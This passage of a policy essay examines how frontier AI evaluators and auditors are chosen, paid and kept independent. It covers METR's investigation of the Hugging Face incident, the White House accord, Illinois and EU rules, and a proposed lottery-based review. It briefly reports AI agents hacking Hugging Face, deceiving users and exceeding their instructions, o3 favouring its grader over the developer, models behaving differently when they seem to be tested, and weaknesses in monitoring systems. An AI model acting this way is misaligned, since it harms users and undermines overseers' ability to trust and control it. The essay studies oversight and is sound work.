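| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Punishment for an unflattering report | Donors funded METR, so OpenAI couldn't cut its budget |
| The same access as senior staff who do comparable work | A company choosing what the evaluator sees | OpenAI supplied datasets, some of them at METR's request |

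The first condition is looser than METR's own policy because it permits a flat fee. It bans rewards that depend on the findings, which could in principle include future access, but a company can always give another reason for not inviting an evaluator back. A multi-year access agreement that the company couldn't end over a critical report would remove more of the pressure.

The third condition also leaves companies some room, because it allows redactions that protect "critical interests in intellectual property". OpenAI gave intellectual property as its reason for limiting quotations in the Hugging Face report. Unless somebody outside the company can judge whether a secret is critical, companies could use the exception to justify many redactions.

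*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules on independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between companies and auditors would have to wait for a cooling-off period, which would make it harder to go easy on a future employer. A company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

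Their four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the whole organisation. It is their near-term goal for the leading companies.
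- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would take still less on trust. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

METR's two reports fall well short of ruling out deception. In the Hugging Face case, for instance, METR saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts, but it relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't. The proposed levels would make such limits easier for readers to notice. Many of the people behind the proposal work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, and would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to look closely at their case for more auditing, but less of a reason to doubt the rules that would restrict their own conduct.

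OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 partly meet these standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

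METR's agreement with OpenAI lets it set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and the access the two have agreed on. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but points out that access to "some of the same internal resources" as researchers is less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

### When access doesn't produce evidence

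A company could open its records to an evaluator and still learn little about whether its models are safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of such access useful. Time is one obstacle. If the three Hugging Face investigators had split the 1,300 transcripts and worked eight hours on each of their six days, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person would need about 50 hours to read even one million.

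METR delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a product of the company under review and the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that these assistants made mistakes, missed data and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case an assistant failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that the assistants were lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

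Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Dangerous behaviour may also depend on how a company monitors its models, and testing the model alone can't reveal how it does so. Embedded evaluators can examine both the earlier stages of development and the monitoring, if they have enough people.

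Apollo proposes that the developer state specific safety claims, which the evaluator would use its access to try to verify or disprove. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to subvert the company's control during internal use. A clear claim makes it harder to present a vague report as a success. But the evaluator still needs records that could prove the claim wrong, and someone has to make sure the company doesn't make only claims that are easy to support.

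Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators could carelessly leak information, and they are also targets for attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Better security at METR would probably do more to justify wider access than further promises of confidentiality.

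### Shared friends and funders

Evaluators and AI companies draw on the same small community. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended, but an investigator's spouse could have an interest in a company before formally joining it. There is no evidence that the relationship affected the findings.

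METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that rules like those for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

The evaluators are also linked to one another. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces names that recur among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member, Guidelight, advised OpenAI and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds are among METR's donors. Many of the groups have grown with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried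 about AI catastrophes.

These ties could bias evaluators in either direction. Friends at a company might make an evaluator more forgiving, while donors who fear an AI catastrophe might reward alarming findings. The two pressures need not cancel out. In the experiment with forensic experts, a short conversation with a lawyer shifted some assessments, so people who believe they are impartial may still be affected.

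According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to the work. Both points are true, and excluding everyone with a friend at a frontier company would leave even fewer qualified evaluators. It would be more practical to keep people off cases where they have close personal ties, and to have a second group examine the same evidence. The second group should have different funders, because agreement between two METR-funded teams would be much less convincing.

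### Credibility and restraint

Companies benefit from being seen to invite outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with outside testers. A company can earn that credit even if the testers change none of its decisions. Apollo Research, which has an interest in embedded evaluations succeeding, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they may not achieve much if their findings carry little weight.

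But METR has published findings that the companies can't have welcomed. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had previously believed only one or two agents were involved. METR also found that agents at the leading companies routinely deceived users or exceeded their instructions to complete hard tasks. In October, after a three-week test with Redwood, METR reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Less than a month later, OpenAI named METR as an embedded evaluator.

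An evaluator that did whatever the companies wanted wouldn't have published these results. They make it hard to dismiss METR's work as public relations, though they don't show what METR left out or toned down. Companies may also hesitate to drop an evaluator after a critical report, because they get credit for outside testing and dropping the evaluator would look bad.

OpenAI says that outside assessments help inform its release decisions. Outsiders could better judge whether they do if the company recorded its plans before each evaluation and published what it changed afterwards. A new safeguard or a delayed launch would be much stronger evidence of influence than a meeting or a note of thanks.

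Even then, the company would decide what to do with the findings. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams similarly say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. METR got more data by asking for it, but if OpenAI had refused, METR could only have told the public what was missing.

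## Laws and proposals on who appoints and pays the AI auditor

Most laws and proposals on AI audits let the company choose and pay its auditor, as most factories in Gujarat did before researchers tried assigning auditors at random. The arrangements differ more in what the auditor may see, who reads the report and what happens after a bad finding. Several are voluntary, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law.

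### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its own models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

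According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is a narrower question than whether a model is safe to release. If a company set its monitoring to catch only the most blatant hacking, and the monitoring did that, the auditor could issue a clean report. Boeing's delegated engineers had a similar problem, because their job was to check designs against written requirements.

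Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could therefore audit them. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter professional standards, but the accord does leave these points open. The gap was avoidable, since the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions for independence 11 days before the signing.

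In early December the companies agreed on a deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming the internal team, hiring an external auditor and announcing a timetable for their technical controls. They must have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

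The auditor may therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and settling its scope later. OpenAI and Anthropic may already have met the requirement, because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" and both companies brought in embedded evaluators in the autumn.

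A company that misses the dates faces no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Public deadlines may still help a little, since journalists can easily ask six companies whether they have hired anyone.

### Laws in Illinois and the European Union

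Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, including the requirement to follow their own published safety framework.

*SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the Illinois terms. The auditor can see all material reasonably necessary for the audit. The report must describe any significant departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls, name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency can read it in full, and the public gets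 a summary.

A named auditor whose report officials can read has more to lose from a careless audit. But the company still hires the auditor, so the conflict of interest remains even when it is disclosed. An annual audit also doesn't review each release, and a company could release several models between audits. It could also comply fully with a safety framework of its own that is weak.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with adequate access, information and time. The company appoints the evaluator, and the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives the results. The Code makes exceptions to this requirement, including for a company that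 searches for a qualified evaluator but can't find one.

The AI Act itself gives the Commission a stronger power. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it lacks information about compliance or wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The company neither chooses nor dismisses these experts. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, this power is for particular investigations, and a company can release a model without undergoing one.

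### Bills and other proposals

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private certifiers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains that the attorney general would have chosen organisations to certify AI models, and that a certificate would have given the developer a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The certifiers would have audited their own independence. Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

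Under that plan, a lenient certifier would have had something very valuable to sell. The attorney general could have removed a certifier if a model it had approved caused significant harm. That would have given certifiers a good reason to be careful, but the penalty would have come only after the harm.

By July 2026, SB 813 had changed a great deal. A state commission would write voluntary standards for audits and set grounds for suspending auditors, including conflicts of interest. Two of the commission's seven original seats would go to businesses that develop or deploy AI. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. SB 813 depended on a companion bill, AB 1405, which would create a register of auditors. It isn't clear whether either bill became law. Legislators had dropped an annual audit requirement from SB 53 before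 passing it in 2025.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. A federal center would license auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke the licenses of auditors who broke them. Large frontier developers would hire a licensed auditor twice a year and hand over unredacted records. The center would read the results and could refer a case to the US attorney general. But developers could still choose the most agreeable licensed firm.

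The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators in their development process (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). A company would have to accept some evaluators, but it could still reject critical ones unless someone else made the choice.

Anthropic published a framework for a law in June 2026. A developer would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review, including any concerns about how the company had behaved. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on any one developer, and said governments should explore licensing.

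A draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was weaker in some respects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. An evaluator's warning would have difficulty meeting that very high threshold, since most evidence before a release concerns what a model might do.

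Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in July 2026, and CNN reported in September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA charges its member firms fees, employs its own examiners and can fine or expel a member, and a government agency supervises it. A similar body for AI would stop each company from hiring its own tester. But the companies paying for it would all want quick approvals, so its independence would depend heavily on who sat on its board and who could overrule it.

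The table compares the arrangements whose main terms are public. Where a text doesn't specify who pays the auditor or who can end the contract, we assume that a company that engages the auditor also pays it and can end the contract.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | What the auditor may see | Who receives the report | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Company | Company | Company | Materials reasonably necessary | State officials, with a public summary | Officials can act on violations, but the audit doesn't block a release |
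| EU AI Act, Article 92 (law) | Commission | Commission | Commission | The model, including source code | Commission | Commission can demand fixes or withdrawal, and can fine |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Company | Company | Company | "Adequate" access and information | AI Office | AI Office can investigate under the Act |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Company | Company | Company | Not defined | Board committee | Company should fix the problem, with no penalty |
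| Great American AI Act (draft) | Company, from licensed firms | Company | Company, while the center can revoke a licence | Unredacted records and staff | Federal center | Referral to the attorney general |
| California SB 813 (July 2026 bill, voluntary standards) | Company | Company | Company, while the state can suspend an auditor | Left to later standards | Left to later standards | No liability for failing a standard alone |
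| Anthropic's June 2026 framework (proposal) | Company | Possibly government or a pooled fund | Company | Unredacted risk report, top models, answers to questions | The public | Regulator could block a release, according to its chief executive |

### An independent release review, step by step

Miles Brundage, who heads the audit research institute AVERI, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". The following design extends that idea to dismissal, access and publication. In a hypothetical example, a company called Tarn wants to release a model on 1 June.

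1. On 15 February, Tarn notifies the regulator. It would have to do the same before using the model widely inside the company. The law guarantees reviewers 12 weeks, so Tarn can't cut the tests short to meet its launch date.
2. The regulator has a list of five qualified organisations. It excludes one that helped build Tarn's safeguards and another whose lead reviewer is married to a Tarn executive, then draws one of the other three in a public lottery. A reputation for leniency no longer brings in work.
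3. A common fund pays the organisation a fixed $2 million for a team of eight and its computing costs, whatever the team finds. All frontier developers contribute through a levy on revenue. Tarn can't withhold the money, and the fee is high enough to pay for real tests, unlike the old fee in Gujarat.
4. The team reviews Tarn's models for two years, then moves to another company. Only the regulator can remove it earlier, for misconduct or poor work, and must publish the reasons. A critical report can't cost the team its access.
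5. The team gets the same access as Tarn's senior safety staff, including earlier versions of the model and private interviews with employees. If Tarn takes a week to hand something over, the review lasts a week longer, so Tarn gains nothing by stalling.
6. Tarn's own testers got the model to complete 6 of 40 hacking tasks. The outside team gives it better tools and more attempts, and it completes 15. The team files its report on 10 May, concluding that the model needs stronger safeguards.
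7. The regulator then holds a second lottery, which selects one review in four for a back-check. It selects this one. A team from another organisation, which hasn't seen the first team's results, spends two weeks repeating a random sample of the tests. Reviewers who skip tests or make up results risk getting caught.
8. The report goes to the regulator and Tarn's board at once, and to the public 30 days later. The regulator's security officer decides what to remove, and the published version marks every cut. Tarn can reply but can't bury the findings.
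9. The regulator must decide within ten working days. It orders the safeguards, and Tarn releases the model on 22 June, three weeks late. Had the regulator rejected the team's advice, it would have had to publish its reasons.

Under nearly every voluntary scheme, companies have no duty to fix the problems that outside testers find. The last step addresses this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including such a duty.

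If six companies each released four models a year, the fund would pay $48 million for 24 reviews. Six back-checks might cost $2 million, and administration another $10 million. If the companies together earned $100 billion a year from AI, a levy of 0.06% would cover the $60 million total. A team would do eight reviews in its two-year term, with a 90% chance that at least one would be back-checked.

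Protecting reviewers this thoroughly could make them object too often. In the earlier model, the design brings k, the reviewer's loss from objecting, close to zero, while the back-checks keep m, the loss from a missed error, high. A purely self-interested reviewer would then object to everything, so the back-checks have to penalise false flags as well. If a reviewer loses f for an unfounded objection, the ratio of losses becomes f/m, which the regulator can set. If the public thinks a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false flag, m should be 19 times f.

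These penalties should apply only to results that a second team can reproduce, such as those from the 15 hacking tasks, and not to judgements about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Too few reviewers and too little time

Qualified people would be the scarcest resource. Each review takes eight people 12 weeks, and each back-check takes eight people two weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, the program would need about 52 full-time reviewers, roughly twice the technical staff listed on METR's website. Even that may be too few. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs somebody to match every role in the development team.

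The regulator could start by reviewing two releases per company each year, which would take about 26 reviewers, and expand as more people learned the work. In the meantime, the other half of the releases would go unreviewed. The regulator would have to choose the releases itself, because companies would otherwise offer their safest models.

Delaying a release hurts a company whose rivals can release first, and users waiting for a better model. Much of the review could take place during training. Apollo Research has proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine earlier versions of a model, its training data and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo argues that this work would not hold up the release.

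In Apollo's own tests, OpenAI's o3 changed its behaviour considerably during a training run. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version followed the grader over the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. Somebody therefore still has to check the finished model, so Tarn would lose some time even in a well-run system.

### Secrets, security and models that recognise a tester

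Letting each side keep its secrets from the other can reduce the risk of leaks and theft. In a pilot published in August 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware stops outsiders from reading. Google couldn't see AVERI's questions, and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The protection slows computing by less than 5%, according to measurements by the chip maker Nvidia. Most of the pilot's cost came from legal agreements and checking code.

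The pilot was small enough to run on one AI chip. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's services helped verify the enclave, so AVERI still had to trust the company to some extent. Google received a confidential report, but no score was made public. The method suits fixed sets of questions better than open-ended investigations, in which a reviewer may not know what to ask until something looks odd. Tarn's reviewers would still need secure rooms, background checks and strict limits on what they could copy.

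Redaction would remain difficult even if the regulator decided what to remove. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that embedded evaluators could publish their findings and that Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary details, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that keeps any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far for instructions on breaking into a hospital, which nobody should publish. But Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, is right that companies will have commercial reasons to argue over every cut. A government security officer might also remove too much, because officials are blamed for leaks more often than for excessive secrecy.

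Even reviewers with good access may not get a realistic test. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer more cautiously when the user seems to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but reviewers should run some tests through ordinary-looking accounts. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says researchers don't yet know how to solve the problem.

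### Friendships, future jobs and shopping for an auditor

Reviewers who work beside a company's staff make friends with them. Edwards calls embedding evaluators "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and two years is long enough for that to happen. Shorter terms would help, but reviewers would know the company less well. Chiodo stresses that auditors need access to people more than to a million documents, so separating them from employees would make their audits worse.

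A reviewer may also hope for a job at Tarn. A one-year cooling-off period would help, but could discourage good people from becoming reviewers. The fund could pay former reviewers during that year. If five people a year needed $300,000 each, that would cost $1.5 million, or 2.5% of the fund. A reviewer willing to wait could still go easy on Tarn, since no reasonable ban lasts a whole career.

Random assignment makes the most difference when a company could otherwise shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose five equally skilled auditors each have an independent 80% chance of objecting to a dangerous model. An auditor drawn by lottery would object 80% of the time. A company that could sound out all five and hire anyone willing to approve would face an objection only if all five objected, or 33% of the time. The real gap would be smaller, because companies couldn't sound out every auditor so thoroughly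 and the auditors would often agree with one another. But a licence only sets a minimum standard, and companies that can shop around will tend to find the auditors closest to it.

Even with the lottery, Tarn could avoid a strict team by holding back a model until that team's term ended, or by releasing the model first in a country without a review. The regulator could reduce such delays by keeping a team on any model it had begun to examine, but only agreements between governments would stop Tarn from releasing models elsewhere first.

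### Dependence on the government

Under this design, reviewers depend on the regulator instead of Tarn, because the regulator decides who gets onto the list and who stays there. An administration that wanted fast releases could fill the list with lenient organisations, and one that disliked a company could delay its models. Governments also have a stake in which models are released because they buy AI for their armed forces and police. These worries are realistic in the United States, where Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI and says companies should police themselves.

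The levy helps because legislators wouldn't vote on the budget each year. Public lotteries and published reasons for removing a reviewer would make interference easier to notice. The right to publish matters most, because it would let the public know if the regulator had ignored a warning. A determined government could still change the law or appoint a regulator willing to ignore warnings in public.

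### The case for auditors hired by the company

A company can hire an auditor without waiting for Congress to create a regulator. It knows which specialists it needs and may share more information with a firm it trusts. Bond ratings offer some support for letting companies pay their own auditors, since one study found that rating agencies paid by issuers predicted defaults better than those paid by investors.

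Several Californian and national business groups argued in a letter opposing AB 1405 that professional standards matter perhaps even more than whether the auditor is a third party. They said auditors should hold certificates, owe a duty of confidentiality, and face legal and reputational consequences for negligence or misconduct. They also described the current AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent". That is a fair objection to requiring audits immediately, but a legal requirement would also give people a reason to enter the profession.

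Financial auditing shows how such rules could work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, made a committee of a listed company's independent directors, not its executives, responsible for hiring the auditor and setting its pay. It also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit and required the lead partner to rotate off after five years. American listed companies must also announce when they change auditors and disclose serious recent disagreements with the old one, which makes it easier to see when a company is shopping for a more lenient auditor.

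The companies in the White House accord could adopt most of this without a new law. Their board committees could hire and dismiss the auditor and announce every change of auditor. They could also follow Desai's advice to disclose any business relationship before the audit begins and have another professional review the audit's quality. These changes would improve oversight and cost very little.

The auditor would still want the client to renew the contract. Brundage cites financial auditing as a warning about a profession gradually coming to rely on its clients' money. Liability also helps less with frontier AI than with financial accounts, because damages from the worst harms could far exceed what the auditor could pay. A firm with $50 million in assets and insurance could cover only 0.5% of the damage from a $10 billion disaster. Victims would also find it hard to prove that a better audit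 would have prevented the harm.

### The case for government inspectors

Government inspectors don't have to win clients, and the law can let them enter a building, question staff and stop a release. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants, which gives them close daily access. Inspectors generally stay at one site for no more than seven years, and the agency recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. Nobody has to choose between licensed auditors, because the inspectors all work for the same agency.

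In his June essay, Amodei suggested an AI regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release, but he wanted qualified third parties to do the mandatory testing. Under the draft Great American AI Act, a federal center would license auditors and also evaluate some systems itself. Such a center could inspect only the cases where a private auditor and a developer disagreed, which would need fewer people than inspecting everything.

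Government pay is the obvious obstacle, because an agency that can't match even a nonprofit's salaries may end up with inspectors who know much less than the engineers they question. Some FAA staff felt this was the case in their meetings with Boeing. If the agency has a single team, nobody independent checks its work, so a blind spot in its methods could affect every company at once. Inspectors also answer to managers who may not support them, as when FAA managers didn't back their own engineer over the 787's batteries. A government inspector would therefore need the right to publish just as much as a private evaluator needs it.
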